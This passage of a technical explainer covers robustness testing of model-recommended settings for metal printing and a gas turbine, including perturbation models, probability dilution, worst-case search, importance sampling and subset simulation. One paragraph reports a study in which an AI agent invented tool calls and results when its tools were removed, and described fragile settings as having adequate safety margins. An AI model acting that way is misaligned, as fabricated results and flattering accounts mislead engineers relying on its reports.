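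A hand calculation for the request with the smallest depth margin shows how directly the assumption determines the answer. Its plain optimum is 200 W and 502 mm/s, and the predicted depth of 140.8 µm is 2.7% above the limit. In one of the agent's scans, 7% more power made the pool about 10% deeper, and 10% less speed made it about 11% deeper. Near this setting, then, depth changes by about 1.4 times the percentage change in power and by about 1.0 times the change in speed, in the opposite direction. Its standard deviation is therefore about

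σ√(1.4² + 1.0² − 2 × 1.4 × 1.0 × ρ).

Dividing the 2.7% margin by this standard deviation and looking up the result in a Gaussian table gives the probability of staying deep enough. The last column shows the lowest published probability among the 17 requests. It probably belongs to this request, because this request had the lowest probability in the basic test.

| Perturbation model | Standard deviation of depth | Hand calculation | Lowest published value |
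|---|---|---|---|
| 1% noise | 1.7% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 2% noise, correlation +0.8 | 1.7% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 2% noise | 3.4% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 2% noise, correlation −0.8 | 4.6% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 3% noise | 5.2% | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| 2% noise and held-out geometry errors | 9.2% | 0.62 | 0.61 |

The agreement is close, so the 1,000 draws add little here to the ratio of the margin to the assumed variation.

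### The cost of a margin

Five of the 17 plain optima already met every margin, so the second search left them unchanged. For the other 12, meeting the margins increased predicted spatter by 5.3% to 39.8%. The median increase was 39.8% for those 12 and 36.4% for all 17.

Much of the extra spatter from the default margins came from a precaution whose benefit the test could not measure. With no restriction beyond the defect limits, the optimum was 160 W and 349 mm/s, at the lowest power in the simulations. Adding a 10 µm depth margin raised the probability of staying Good from 0.77 to 0.96, with 5% geometry errors included, and increased spatter by 17%. The default margins also gave 0.96 but increased spatter by 40%, partly because they keep the setting away from the edge of the simulated range. The model is probably less accurate near that edge, but the draws used the same error size everywhere,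 so the calculated probability did not include any benefit from avoiding it.

A larger margin against one defect can also increase the risk of another. When the required depth margin exceeded 30 µm, the best setting jumped to 304 W and 536 mm/s, where the keyhole limit was closest. The probability of staying Good fell to between 0.90 and 0.92.

### What the draws leave out

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani say their draws omit variation across a build and the model's poorer accuracy at the edge of its data. The simulations cover only single tracks, so they also leave out the heat that builds up as a printer lays many tracks side by side.

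The team has not yet compared the model's defect classes with printed metal. The classes matched the simulations in 93.4% of held-out tracks, but both sets of labels came from the same three limits on pool shape. The comparison therefore tests how well the model reproduces the simulated pool shape, but does not test whether a pool of that shape produces the defect.

The keyhole limit, the depth-to-width ratio at which pores form, is particularly uncertain, with published values ranging from 1.0 to 2.2. Changing the limit from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the share of the power and speed range classed as Good from 6% to 29%. The setting at 304 W and 536 mm/s has a ratio of about 1.13 and a 1.00 probability of staying Good under 2% noise, but with a limit of 1.0 it would be defective even without noise.

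The draws also start from the setting the optimiser returned, so they can't show whether the agent passed on the right request or reported the right answer. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani tested this separately with 145 prompts, each run five times. When a prompt required the agent to read a power and speed, it passed the intended values in 320 of 325 runs. In one failure, it read "350 - 100 watts" as a range instead of a subtraction. Every spatter value and defect class the team checked matched the tool's output. All 65 recommendations for feasible optimisation requests met their constraints.

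The agent was less reliable when a tool did not supply a fact it needed. In 8 of 50 runs with out-of-range inputs, it gave a wrong range for the model's training data. This stopped once the tools returned the range. When all tools were removed but the instructions were unchanged, the agent invented tool calls in 80% of runs, sometimes with invented results.

The agent also described safety margins too favourably, even when its numbers were right. It called a depth of 142 µm adequate, although that is only 5 µm above the limit. It said the 160 W optimum had a margin against process drift, although that setting was near the lack-of-fusion limit and at the edge of the data. An engineer who relied on these descriptions could choose a fragile setting even after a correct Monte Carlo test. Showing the measured margin and the computed probability beside the agent's answer would reduce this risk.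 The error rates apply to one model version and may differ for newer ones.

### When the best setting moves

So far, the assumed noise has changed the score of a fixed recommendation. If the optimiser itself accounts for noise, the assumption also changes which setting it recommends.

Aldeghi, Häse and colleagues (2021), in *Golem*, developed an algorithm that looks for the best average result under input noise. Instead of f(x), it optimises

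g(x) = E[f(x + d)],

where d is the random change in the inputs and E is the average over it. The algorithm fits decision trees, which divide the range of inputs into boxes and predict a constant value in each. It then multiplies each box's prediction by the probability that the noisy input falls in that box, and adds up the results. This gives the average for the fitted trees without any random sampling.

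In a one-dimensional example, the function to be minimised has a deep, narrow valley at x ≈ 0.15 and a broader one at x ≈ 0.7. With little noise the best setting is 0.15, but with enough noise it becomes 0.7.

The reason is easy to calculate for a bell-shaped peak of height A and width w. Under Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average result at the centre of the peak is

A w/√(w² + σ²).

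Suppose a narrow peak (w = 0.05) improves a turbine's efficiency by 1.0 percentage point, and a broad peak far from it (w = 0.20) improves it by 0.8 points:

| Noise in the scaled input | Average gain at narrow peak | Average gain at broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.72 |

The two peaks are about equal when the noise is 0.04. If the engineer's noise estimate is near that value, a small error in it can result in a completely different operating condition for the plant.

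Aldeghi and colleagues fitted a model of a chemical analysis instrument to 1,386 experiments and found that the assumed noise barely affected the best value of one setting but substantially changed that of another. They assumed noise of 10%, 20% or 30% of each setting's permitted range. The best tubing volume stayed near 0.3 mL, although the expected signal fell from about 1,500 units at 10% noise to slightly above 1,000 at 20%. A wrong noise estimate would therefore give a wrong forecast but nearly the right tubing volume. The best sample loop volume was about 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 mL at the three noise levels. If the true noise were 20%, an engineer who assumed 10% would choose too small a loop volume, and one who assumed 30% would choose one that was too large.

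Overestimating the noise is therefore also a poor default, though it may seem cautious, because it can give up performance for protection against variation that never occurs. Golem also optimises an average, so a safety-critical recommendation still needs a separate count of failures.

### Obtaining a perturbation model from plant data

The noise in the 395 MW turbine study was 1% of each input's recorded standard deviation, a convenient round number. A better perturbation model starts from how far the actual value deviates from the set point while the plant is being controlled to that set point. The full spread of the operating records is usually too wide because it includes deliberate changes. For example, a turbine's fuel flow varies over a year mostly because operators ask for different amounts of power.

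The engineer can select steady periods, subtract the set point from each measurement, and calculate the variances and correlations of the differences. If sensor noise is independent of the real fluctuation, their variances add up to the measured variance, so the engineer can subtract the noise variance to estimate the variance of the real fluctuation. Physical bounds also limit the distributions. Aldeghi and colleagues cut theirs off at zero because a volume or flow cannot be negative.

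Detecting a constant sensor error requires evidence other than the sensor's own records. If a thermometer reads 3 °C too low, the controller will bring the reading to its set point, and the records will show the intended temperature while the metal runs 3 °C too hot. Calibration against an independent instrument can detect this error.

Slow drift shifts the centre of the distribution as well as widening it. If a laser loses 3% of its power at a steady rate between services, the average loss at a random time is 1.5%, with a standard deviation of 3/√12 = 0.87%. Adding independent short-term noise of 0.5% and a calibration uncertainty of 1% gives a total standard deviation of 1.4%. This is smaller than the 2% in the printing test, but the average power loss uses up most of the depth margin for the setting at 200 W and 502 mm/s. The probability of staying deep enough falls to about 62%, even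 with no error in speed, compared with 78% in the symmetric 2% model. Just before a service, when the full 3% is missing, the predicted pool is too shallow even without noise.

New plants may have few useful records. Coppitters, Laterre and colleagues (2026), in *Designing in an Unpredictable World*, warn that analysts often fall back on uniform or normal distributions when data are sparse. A uniform distribution gives no probability to values outside its range, and fitting a normal one means estimating rare extremes from limited information about the centre. They suggest asking experts for percentiles instead of means and variances, because experts tend to estimate percentiles more consistently. For example, an engineer might expect a fuel's heating value to fall below 48 MJ/kg in 5% of deliveries and to exceed 50 MJ/kg in another 5%. With a normal distribution, these estimates imply a mean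 of 49 MJ/kg and a standard deviation of 0.61 MJ/kg. The normal distribution is still an assumption, and it matters most far from the centre, where many safety limits lie.

### Describing the range of operating conditions

A perturbation model describes variation around one setting. A complete test also needs to cover the weather, loads and other conditions in which the system will operate. Developers of automated vehicles and aircraft call these conditions the operational design domain.

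Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose building the domain from records. Their method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x) on each recorded condition, equal to 1 at that condition and falling towards 0 with distance. It combines these functions into a score,

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x))(1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x)),

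which is high if x is close to at least one record. A condition belongs to the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. Held-out records set the threshold so that it wrongly excludes no more than a chosen share of similar future conditions.

The resulting region can have curves and holes, unlike the single ellipsoid of a Mahalanobis constraint. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on aircraft collision-avoidance data by removing the records from one area and checking whether the method still included that area. A convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the remaining records, wrongly included 54.7% of held-out points from that area. The new method included 4.2%, or 0.55% after the team marked conditions in the area as excluded.

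The method also rejected many valid conditions because the aircraft records did not cover them. With a threshold meant to exclude 10% of conditions like those in the records, it accepted only 59% of valid test conditions in the vertical part of the system and 46% in the horizontal part. Christensen and colleagues stress that the domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. A dangerous condition that appears in the records stays inside the domain unless someone marks it as excluded.

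Their method also removes duplicate records, so the domain does not show how often each condition occurs, which is needed to calculate a failure probability. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes listing the possible conditions in a structured catalogue. The engineer specifies the probability of each condition and how the conditions depend on each other, such as how season affects temperature. An algorithm then completes the joint distribution, from which a test can draw cases.

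Wiesbrock's simplest example is an image classifier that correctly identifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs would measure 94% accuracy, while one with the proportions reversed would measure 86%. With Germany's ratio of about three dogs to four cats, the accuracy is 90.7%. The two testers' measurements are correct, but their test sets didn't match the mix of animals the classifier would be used on.

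Suppose a turbine setting fails in 0.2% of draws in cool weather and 3% in hot weather. The overall failure probability is 0.48% if 10% of operation is in hot weather, and it rises to 1.6% if half of operation is. Reporting the two conditional probabilities lets another plant weight them by its own climate without repeating the simulations.

### When more uncertainty makes a system look safer

In the printing test, larger assumed errors made the plain optima look worse. This happens when a prediction is inside a one-sided limit, because a wider distribution puts more draws beyond the limit. But if failure occurs only in a small region, a very wide distribution puts most draws outside it, so the computed failure probability falls.

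Balch, Martin and Ferson (2019), in *Satellite conjunction analysis and the false confidence theorem*, examined how poorer tracking data can make a collision appear less likely when two satellites pass close to each other, an effect known as probability dilution.

Consider two satellites that collide if their centres pass within R = 10 m of each other. Tracking data give an estimated miss distance of d = 100 m, with an error of standard deviation σ in each of the two directions across their relative path. When R is small compared with σ, the computed collision probability is approximately

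(R²/2σ²) exp(−d²/2σ²).

| Tracking error σ | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 30 m | 0.02% |
| 50 m | 0.27% |
| 71 m | 0.37% |
| 200 m | 0.11% |
| 1,000 m | 0.005% |

The computed collision probability rises until the tracking error σ is about 71 m and then falls. Suppose the operator moves the satellite only if this probability exceeds 0.01%. With a tracking error of 1,000 m, an estimated miss distance of zero still gives only 0.005%, so the operator would never move the satellite, even if it really were on a collision course.

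Balch and colleagues call this false confidence, meaning that a method consistently assigns a high probability to a statement, such as "there will be no collision", whether or not it is true. They argue that the problem affects probability distributions for unknown fixed quantities in general, including those in satellite tracking. It does not arise in the same way when a quantity really fluctuates. A machine whose speed varies over a wide range does spend less time in any narrow band, but the satellites' paths do not spread out when the tracking gets worse.

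A similar error could occur in a plant with a narrow forbidden range. Suppose a rotor suffers damage if its speed is within 10 rpm of a resonance, and a calculation places the resonance 50 rpm above the recommended speed. If the calculation has a standard deviation of 50 rpm, the computed failure probability is 9.7%. If the calculation is much less precise, with a standard deviation of 500 rpm, the probability falls to 1.6%. The rotor is no safer in the second case, because the precision of the calculation doesn't affect where the resonance is.

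The balling rule in the printing test also covers only a band, length-to-width ratios between 2.35 and 3.7, although balling becomes more likely above 3.7. This caused no error in the original simulations because every pool with a higher ratio was also too shallow and already counted as defective. But a draw with separate errors in depth and length could produce a deep pool with a ratio above 3.7, which the test would class as Good. The published results are probably unaffected, since the ratio at any Good setting below the band would have to rise by more than half to exceed 3.7. Much larger assumed errors, however, could make balling appear less likely. Removing the upper bound would fix this.

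### Bounds and sets of distributions

One response to false confidence is to ask whether the data are compatible with failure, instead of how probable failure is. In the satellite example, a 95% confidence region for the miss position is a circle of radius 2.45σ around the estimate. The operator moves the satellite if that circle touches the collision zone. With σ = 1,000 m, the radius is 2,450 m, so an estimated miss of 100 m now triggers a manoeuvre. If the satellites really are on a collision course, the circle will contain their true miss position 95% of the time, so the rule overlooks at most 5% of such cases. Balch and colleagues show that acting whenever uncertainty regions overlap keeps the collision risk at or below a level the operator chooses.

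Poor tracking would lead to many false alarms. The operator would have to respond to almost every estimated miss below about 2.5 km, although very few would end in a collision. Better tracking reduces both the false alarms and the real uncertainty.

Another reply is to use a set of probability distributions. Coppitters and colleagues use probability boxes, which contain every distribution between a lower and an upper cumulative curve. In the metal-temperature example with a limit of 510 °C, suppose the engineer knows only that the mean is between 497 and 503 °C and the standard deviation is between 3 and 5 °C. For Gaussian distributions, the failure probability is then between 0.0007% and 8.1%. If the engineer is less certain and widens either range, the upper bound rises or stays the same.

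This protection disappears if the engineer gives every mean in the range equal probability and reports the average failure probability, because that turns the set back into a single distribution and makes dilution possible again. The two-loop test avoids the averaging if the engineer reports the highest failure probability among all plausible models, but a small random sample of models can miss the worst one.

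Bounds may be too wide to support a decision. An operator with a 1% failure limit could neither accept nor reject the metal-temperature setting on a range from 0.0007% to 8.1%. Searching the set also takes more computation. Coppitters and colleagues reduce the computation by fitting one polynomial model that takes the uncertain means and variances as extra inputs, which avoids running a full simulation inside another. They consider a single distribution practical for quantities such as outdoor conditions and standard fuel properties, where most of the uncertainty is real variation. They recommend sets where ignorance about the distribution could change the design.

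Even a set of distributions can be too narrow. If the metal's true mean temperature is 506 °C and its standard deviation is 5 °C, the failure probability is 21%, which is above the set's upper bound of 8.1%. The engineer needs evidence for the ends of the ranges as much as they would for a single distribution.

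## Searching for failures that random sampling misses

When failures are rare, a setting can pass a random test by luck. An engineer can instead look for failures deliberately, by searching for the smallest change that breaks a limit or by steering the random draws towards dangerous conditions. Such a search often finds a failure close to a setting that passed a random test. Both results can be correct, because a random test estimates how often failures happen, while a worst-case search measures how close the nearest one is.

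### Nine small changes in the same direction

Suppose a setting has nine inputs that vary independently with bell-shaped distributions, and the change in each input is measured in that input's standard deviations. The length of a change d is √(d₁² + … + d₉²). Each squared term averages 1, so a typical length is about √9 = 3.

Suppose also that the system fails when the nine changes add up to 9 or more. This failure boundary is flat, and the shortest change that reaches it raises every input by one standard deviation. That change has a length of 3, the same as a typical random change. An operator watching any single input would see nothing unusual.

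Random draws rarely cross the boundary. The sum of the nine changes has a standard deviation of 3, so a sum of 9 or more is at least three standard deviations above the mean and has a probability of 0.00135. About 44% of draws have a length of at least 3, but only one in 324 of those causes a failure. In the rest, some inputs rise while others fall, and the effects largely cancel. A 1,000-run test would have a 26% chance of finding no failures.

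Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result for programs that sort images into classes. If there are d inputs and a flat boundary is a distance r away, a change in a random direction must have a length of about √d × r, up to a constant factor, to reach the boundary. In the nine-input example, half of all random lines through the setting must extend at least 12.4 standard deviations to meet the boundary, about four times the shortest distance. This ratio grows as inputs are added. For a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that the robustness to random noise is at least 15 times the worst-case robustness.

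Fawzi and colleagues also considered a worst-case change restricted to m randomly chosen directions, for which the required length is about √(d/m) × r. The nine-input example fits this formula. If a faulty controller can move only four of the inputs, it has to raise each by 2.25 standard deviations, a change of length 4.5, which equals √(9/4) × 3.

For curved boundaries, their result holds only if the curvature is small, and for random noise the permitted curvature shrinks as d grows. With nine inputs, if the safe region were a ball with a radius of three standard deviations around the setting, 44% of random draws would fail. If the only failures were in a tiny pocket at the same distance, almost no draws would fail. A worst-case radius therefore gives only a loose upper limit on the failure probability. For a radius of five standard deviations, the probability is at most 0.3% whatever the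 boundary's shape, while a flat boundary would give 0.00003%.

### The largest safe radius for the 395 MW turbine

*Data-driven Bi-level Optimization of Thermal Power Systems with embedded Artificial Neural Networks* applies a worst-case search to the 395 MW gas turbine. It looks for the setting x with the largest radius ρ within which the predicted efficiency f stays above a target:

maximise ρ, subject to f(x + δ) ≥ target for every δ with δᵀΣ⁻¹δ ≤ ρ².

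Here δ is a change in the nine inputs and Σ is their covariance in the plant's records, so ρ is a Mahalanobis distance. A second constraint keeps x near past operating data. The problem is "bi-level" because one optimisation sits inside another. The outer one chooses x and ρ. The inner one, which the paper calls an adversary, searches for the change δ that lowers efficiency the most.

With a target of 42%, the radius was 1.38. At the worst point at that radius, fuel flow was 42.0 pounds per second, down from 49.6, and compressor discharge pressure was 262 psi, down from 312. Lowering the target to 39% increased the radius to 2.54, and the worst point moved to 35.6 pounds per second and 219 psi.

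These worst points closely resemble a turbine running at part load, when fuel flow and pressure normally fall together and efficiency drops. The recorded standard deviation of fuel flow is about 6 pounds per second, so the fuel change at the 42% target is nearly 1.3 standard deviations, which accounts for most of the radius. The search has probably found how far an operator could turn the plant down before efficiency fell below the target. That may be useful, but it doesn't measure how well the setting withstands a fluctuating valve.

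The cause is the choice of Σ, which includes variation from deliberate load changes. If inputs varied around the recommended setting as widely as they do across all the records, a flat boundary 1.38 standard deviations away would give a failure probability of 8.4%. With the same correlations but only 1% of that spread, the same boundary would be 138 standard deviations away.

The team checked the radius by drawing 10,000 perturbations with the recorded correlations, and the efficiencies they plotted for the 42% and 39% targets stayed above the target. But the check used the same network. If that network overestimated efficiency by 0.4 percentage points, which was the earlier network's typical test error, the true 42% radius would be about 0.15 shorter, judging by how the radius changes between the two targets. The optimiser could also place the setting itself as far out as the 95th percentile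 of recorded Mahalanobis distances, but the team discarded draws beyond the 90th, so some conditions inside the claimed radius went unchecked.

### What a local solver fails to guarantee

Running a full inner search for every candidate setting would be slow, so the team replaced it with the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, a set of equations that normally hold at the minimum of a smooth function under constraints. They then solved everything as a single problem with IPOPT, which looks for a local optimum.

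The KKT conditions can hold at many points on a neural network's curved surface, including points that are not the worst in the region. If the solver returns one of these, a more damaging change may exist within the same radius, which would make the reported radius too large. In the extreme case, the recommended setting is at the top of a smooth efficiency peak, where the slope is zero, so making no change satisfies the equations for any radius. The published worst points are far from the recommended settings, so this extreme error did not occur, but the results do not rule out worse points elsewhere.

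The study's benchmarks demonstrate the risk. The correct objective value for the simplest one is 5, but IPOPT returned 9.8 with the exact equations and 12.98 with the neural networks. BARON, a solver designed to find global optima, returned 5.0 and 4.976, respectively.

IPOPT also gave erratic results when the team maximised the turbine's power while minimising its heat rate. They tried 21 tolerances for the distance from past data, and IPOPT found no feasible solution for 11 of them. At tolerances of 88% and 89%, which define nearly the same region, it found maximum powers of 381 MW and 402 MW.

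The paper gives two heat rates for the 402 MW solution: 7,542 kJ/kWh in the abstract and conclusion, and 8,159 in the main text and detailed results. These correspond to efficiencies of 47.7% and 44.1%, both higher than the 42.97% maximum in the plant's records. The 8,159 figure is more believable because it differs from the best recorded performance by about one typical test error of the heat-rate network, while the 7,542 figure differs by nearly four.

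A global solver could probably answer the question for networks this small, with 12 hidden units for power and 16 for heat rate, but the answer would apply only to the networks themselves.

### Importance sampling

A worst-case search finds a failure but does not show how likely failure is. Importance sampling estimates that probability by sampling dangerous conditions more often and then correcting for the oversampling.

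Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, writes the failure probability as an integral,

p = ∫ I(x) π(x) dx,

where π is the probability density of the inputs under the perturbation model, and I(x) is 1 if x fails and 0 if it passes. Multiplying and dividing by another density q leaves the integral unchanged:

p = ∫ I(x) [π(x)/q(x)] q(x) dx.

The engineer can therefore draw x₁ to x_N from q and calculate

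p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), with w(x) = π(x)/q(x).

The weight w is small for conditions that q produces more often than the real variation would. The estimate is right on average as long as q can produce every failure that π can.

In the nine-input example, a good choice of q adds one standard deviation to every input, which centres the draws on the nearest failure point. Half of the draws then fail. If u is the sum of a draw's nine changes divided by 3, the draw's weight is exp(4.5 − 3u), so a failing draw counts as at most 0.011 of a failure. With 1,000 runs, the relative standard error is about 6%, compared with 86% for plain sampling. Plain sampling would need about 220 times as many runs to reach the same error.

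The reduction in runs is larger for rarer failures. With a flat boundary and the same kind of shift, estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes about 540 runs, instead of the 10⁸ that plain sampling needs.

Those savings depend on shifting the draws towards the regions where the system fails. Suppose the nine-input system also fails when the changes add up to −9 or less, which doubles the true failure probability to 0.0027. Each draw from the shifted distribution has about a one-in-a-billion chance of landing in this second failure region. A 1,000-run test would almost certainly give an estimate of about 0.00135, with a standard error of 6% and no sign that half the failure probability was missing.

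A common precaution is to take some of the draws, perhaps 10%, from the original distribution. This limits every weight to 10, which prevents a single draw from dominating the estimate. But 100 ordinary draws would have only a 13% chance of finding the second region, so the precaution doesn't replace a search for other ways to fail.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation approaches a rare failure in stages and does not require the engineer to know its location beforehand. Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced it in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation* (2001), with examples that included a five-storey building in an earthquake. The method expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones:

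P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F | F_m).

Each event contains the next, and P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ given that F₁ has occurred.

Suppose metal temperature has a mean of 500 °C and a standard deviation of 4 °C, as before, but the limit is now 519 °C. The failure probability is about 10⁻⁶, and a plain 1,000-run test would almost certainly find no failures. Subset simulation could reach the limit in six steps, each with a probability of 0.1:

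| Step | Temperature exceeded | Probability given the previous step | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 505.1 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻¹ |
| 2 | 509.3 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻² |
| 3 | 512.4 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 514.9 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 5 | 517.1 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 6 | 519.0 °C | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ |

The algorithm sets the intermediate temperatures during the run. It runs 1,000 ordinary draws, keeps the hottest 100, and places the first threshold just below them. It then builds a chain of new draws from each of these 100 by making small random changes to the inputs. It rejects any change that would take the temperature below the threshold, and accepts or rejects the others so that the draws keep the right distribution. This technique is called Markov chain Monte Carlo. The algorithm then keeps the hottest 100 of the 1,000 draws above 505.1 °C and repeats the process.

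The whole calculation takes 5,500 runs. If the draws were independent, its relative standard error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need about 18 million runs to match that. The real error is larger because neighbouring draws in a chain are correlated. In one of Zuev's examples, where the failure probability was 10⁻¹⁰, 9,100 runs gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰. In a second example, with 1,000 inputs, plain sampling did equally well when the failure probability was above about 10⁻³, so the more complex method is worthwhile only for rarer failures.

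### When the stages lead to the wrong failure

Subset simulation assumes that the draws closest to failure at an early stage will lead to the important failures later. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives counterexamples to this assumption.

*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) measures the resulting error in a similar case. The system has two independent Gaussian inputs and fails if the first exceeds 4 standard deviations or the second exceeds 5. The first condition accounts for about 99% of the failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Near the centre of the input distribution, however, raising the second input brings the system towards failure much faster than raising the first. The early stages therefore keep the draws with a high second input, and the later stages usually find only the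 failures where that input exceeds 5.

Kanjilal and Bect repeated the calculation 10,000 times with 500 draws per stage, or about 4,500 runs each time. The average estimate, 3.23 × 10⁻⁵, was almost exactly right, but a single calculation was typically off by a factor of about 78. The average was accurate because a few large overestimates offset many underestimates. Judging by these figures, roughly four in five calculations seem to have missed the main failure region entirely.

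Plain sampling with 4,500 runs would have had a slightly smaller relative standard error than subset simulation (2.6 compared with 2.9). It would usually have found no failures, which an engineer would recognise as inconclusive. Subset simulation usually gave a definite probability that was about a hundred times too low.

Kanjilal and Bect's remedy divides the input space into sectors and keeps some draws in each. This reduced the typical error to a factor of about 3 when the sectors separated the two failure regions. When one sector contained the main region and half of the other, the error was as large as before. The engineer therefore still needs some idea of where failures might be, or enough sectors to cover the possibilities.

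A confidence interval from a single calculation may not reveal the problem. Breitung repeated subset simulation 500 times on a standard example and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, so an interval based on their mean and standard deviation would be misleading. The logarithms of the estimates were closer to a bell-shaped distribution. *Subset sampling method*, part of the documentation for the reliability software package OpenTURNS, also warns about counterexamples and recommends using any physical insight into the system to avoid large errors.

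### Failures that build up over time

The methods described so far use a fixed list of inputs, but many failures develop through a sequence of disturbances. Adaptive stress testing searches for such sequences in a simulator. At each time step, a search program chooses the next disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. The program scores higher for choosing more probable disturbances and receives a large penalty if the simulation ends without a failure. Over many simulations, it learns to produce the most probable failures it can find. The search often uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's choices according to the resulting scores.

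A simple version of the metal-temperature example shows why the sequence of disturbances matters. Suppose the temperature's deviation from 500 °C each minute is 0.8 times the previous minute's deviation plus a new disturbance with a standard deviation of 2.4 °C. The long-run standard deviation of the temperature is still 4 °C. Raising the metal from 500 to 510 °C in one minute would take a very rare disturbance of 4.2 standard deviations. A run of disturbances in the same direction, ending with 1.8, 2.3, 2.9 and 3.6 °C, reaches the same limit without any of them exceeding 1.5 standard deviations. The probability density of this run is about 260 times that of the single large disturbance.

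The most probable failure in this example can be calculated from a formula, but adaptive stress testing is meant for simulators where no such formula exists. It can show an engineer how a failure develops, but the sequence it finds is only one of many, so the search does not measure the overall failure probability. The search can also converge on one kind of failure and miss others, as the local solver did in the turbine study.

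A learned failure sampler is a generative model trained on the failures found so far to produce similar examples. The engineer can use this model as the distribution q in importance sampling if its probability density is available to calculate the weights. If training has missed a type of failure, the estimate is likely to miss it too.

Training is difficult because the training data contain few examples of what the learner is supposed to learn. He and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity". For self-driving cars, they note that the random error in the training signal grows exponentially as safety-critical data become rarer. Concentrating training on the few moments that affect whether a crash occurs can reduce this problem.

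A claimed speed-up should include the runs used for training. If a sampler needs 50,000 training runs before it can estimate a probability of 10⁻⁶ with 540 more, the speed-up over 10⁸ plain runs is about 2,000-fold. Counting only the final 540 would give 185,000-fold. The estimate also needs checking against plain sampling, which is easiest with a fast learned plant model. For a slow simulator, the engineer can lower the limit until failures are common enough for both methods to measure. Agreement at the lower limit is encouraging, but new kinds of failure may appear at the real one.

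### What formal verification proves

Formal verification can prove that a network's output stays within a limit for every input in a stated region. One technique, interval bound propagation, calculates lower and upper bounds on the values in each part of the network and carries these ranges through to the output.

Consider a tiny network that predicts metal temperature from two scaled inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1:

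T = 500 + 3 max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 2 max(0, x₁ − x₂).

Each of the two maxima can be as high as 2, so the technique proves that T is at most 500 + 6 + 4 = 510 °C. The true maximum is only 506 °C, because x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ cannot both equal 2 at the same point. Splitting the region at x₂ = 0 lowers the bound to 507 °C in the lower half and 508 °C in the upper half, which proves that T never exceeds 508 °C.

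Further splitting would tighten the bound, but the work can grow quickly. Halving the range of each of nine inputs produces 512 regions, and halving them again produces 262,144. He and colleagues cite this exponential growth and overly cautious bounds as reasons complete proofs have not succeeded for complex systems such as self-driving cars. Small plant models are much easier to verify.

Worst-case search gives a lower bound on the true maximum, and verification gives an upper bound. If a search finds an input that gives 505 °C, the maximum is at least 505 °C, and the verification proves that it is at most 508 °C. A local solver gives only the lower bound. Verifying the turbine's efficiency network over the ellipsoid of radius 1.38 would provide the missing guarantee about the network.

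The proof would cover only the tiny network's predictions, not the turbine itself. If the turbine can run 3 °C hotter than the network predicts, a bound of 508 °C on the prediction allows the metal to reach 511 °C, above a 510 °C limit. Extending the proof to the turbine would require a guaranteed bound on the prediction error throughout the region, which a finite set of plant records cannot supply without further assumptions.

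A proof about a network is more useful when the network is part of the working system, as in aircraft collision avoidance, because the proof then covers the software that makes the decision. It still relies on assumptions about the aircraft's response and the sensor readings.

### Implausible failures and missed ones

Engineers disagree about how much weight to give worst-case results. One objection is that the conditions may never occur. In the nine-input example, the worst change requires all nine inputs to rise together, and if they are independent, the boundary is crossed only 0.135% of the time. A plant that reduced its output to guard against every such combination would gain very little safety. Requiring proof against all possible conditions could also keep a useful system out of service indefinitely. For this reason, He and colleagues argue that developers should aim to prove that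 the failure probability is below an accepted threshold.

Worst-case testing is useful because the inputs may not be independent. A single cause, such as a faulty reference sensor or a heatwave, can push many of them the same way. If every pair of the nine inputs had a correlation of 0.5, the failure probability would rise from 0.135% to 9%. A random test that assumed independence would miss most of this risk however many draws it used, while the worst-case search would already have found the dangerous combination.

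The argument for random testing is strongest when records show how the inputs vary together, and weakest for variables that react to the system. The two kinds of variable can be treated differently, as He and colleagues suggest. A test of a self-driving car can draw the weather from a distribution, because weather does not depend on what the car does. People may change their behaviour in response to the car, so the test can assume the worst behaviour that the law and knowledge of the situation reasonably allow. In a plant, a test could draw outside air temperature from weather records and assume the worst credible response from an operator who misunderstands a recommendation.

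If the inputs have a known distribution, an engineer can also run a worst-case search to find the dangerous combination, then use importance sampling centred on it to estimate how often failures of that kind occur. Repeating the estimate with several plausible correlations shows whether the risk is negligible or depends on an unchecked assumption. In the nine-input example, the engineer could check that assumption by looking through the plant's records for times when all nine inputs rose together.

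## Simulation tests of automated decisions in aviation and spaceflight

A recommended set point stays fixed while a robustness test varies the conditions around it. An automated system flying an aircraft or a lunar lander instead makes a new decision every few seconds, and each decision changes the vehicle's position and speed at the next one. Small errors can build up, or later decisions can correct them, so engineers have to simulate the whole sequence to find out which happens.

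A closed-loop Monte Carlo run does this as follows:

1. Draw the starting position and speed, the vehicle's parameters (such as mass and thrust) and any sensor errors that stay constant during the run.
2. Add fresh sensor noise to the true state, and give the result to the decision logic.
3. Apply the resulting command through the equations of motion, together with a random disturbance such as a gust.
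4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vehicle lands, passes the other aircraft or breaks a limit.
5. Score the whole trajectory as one pass or fail.

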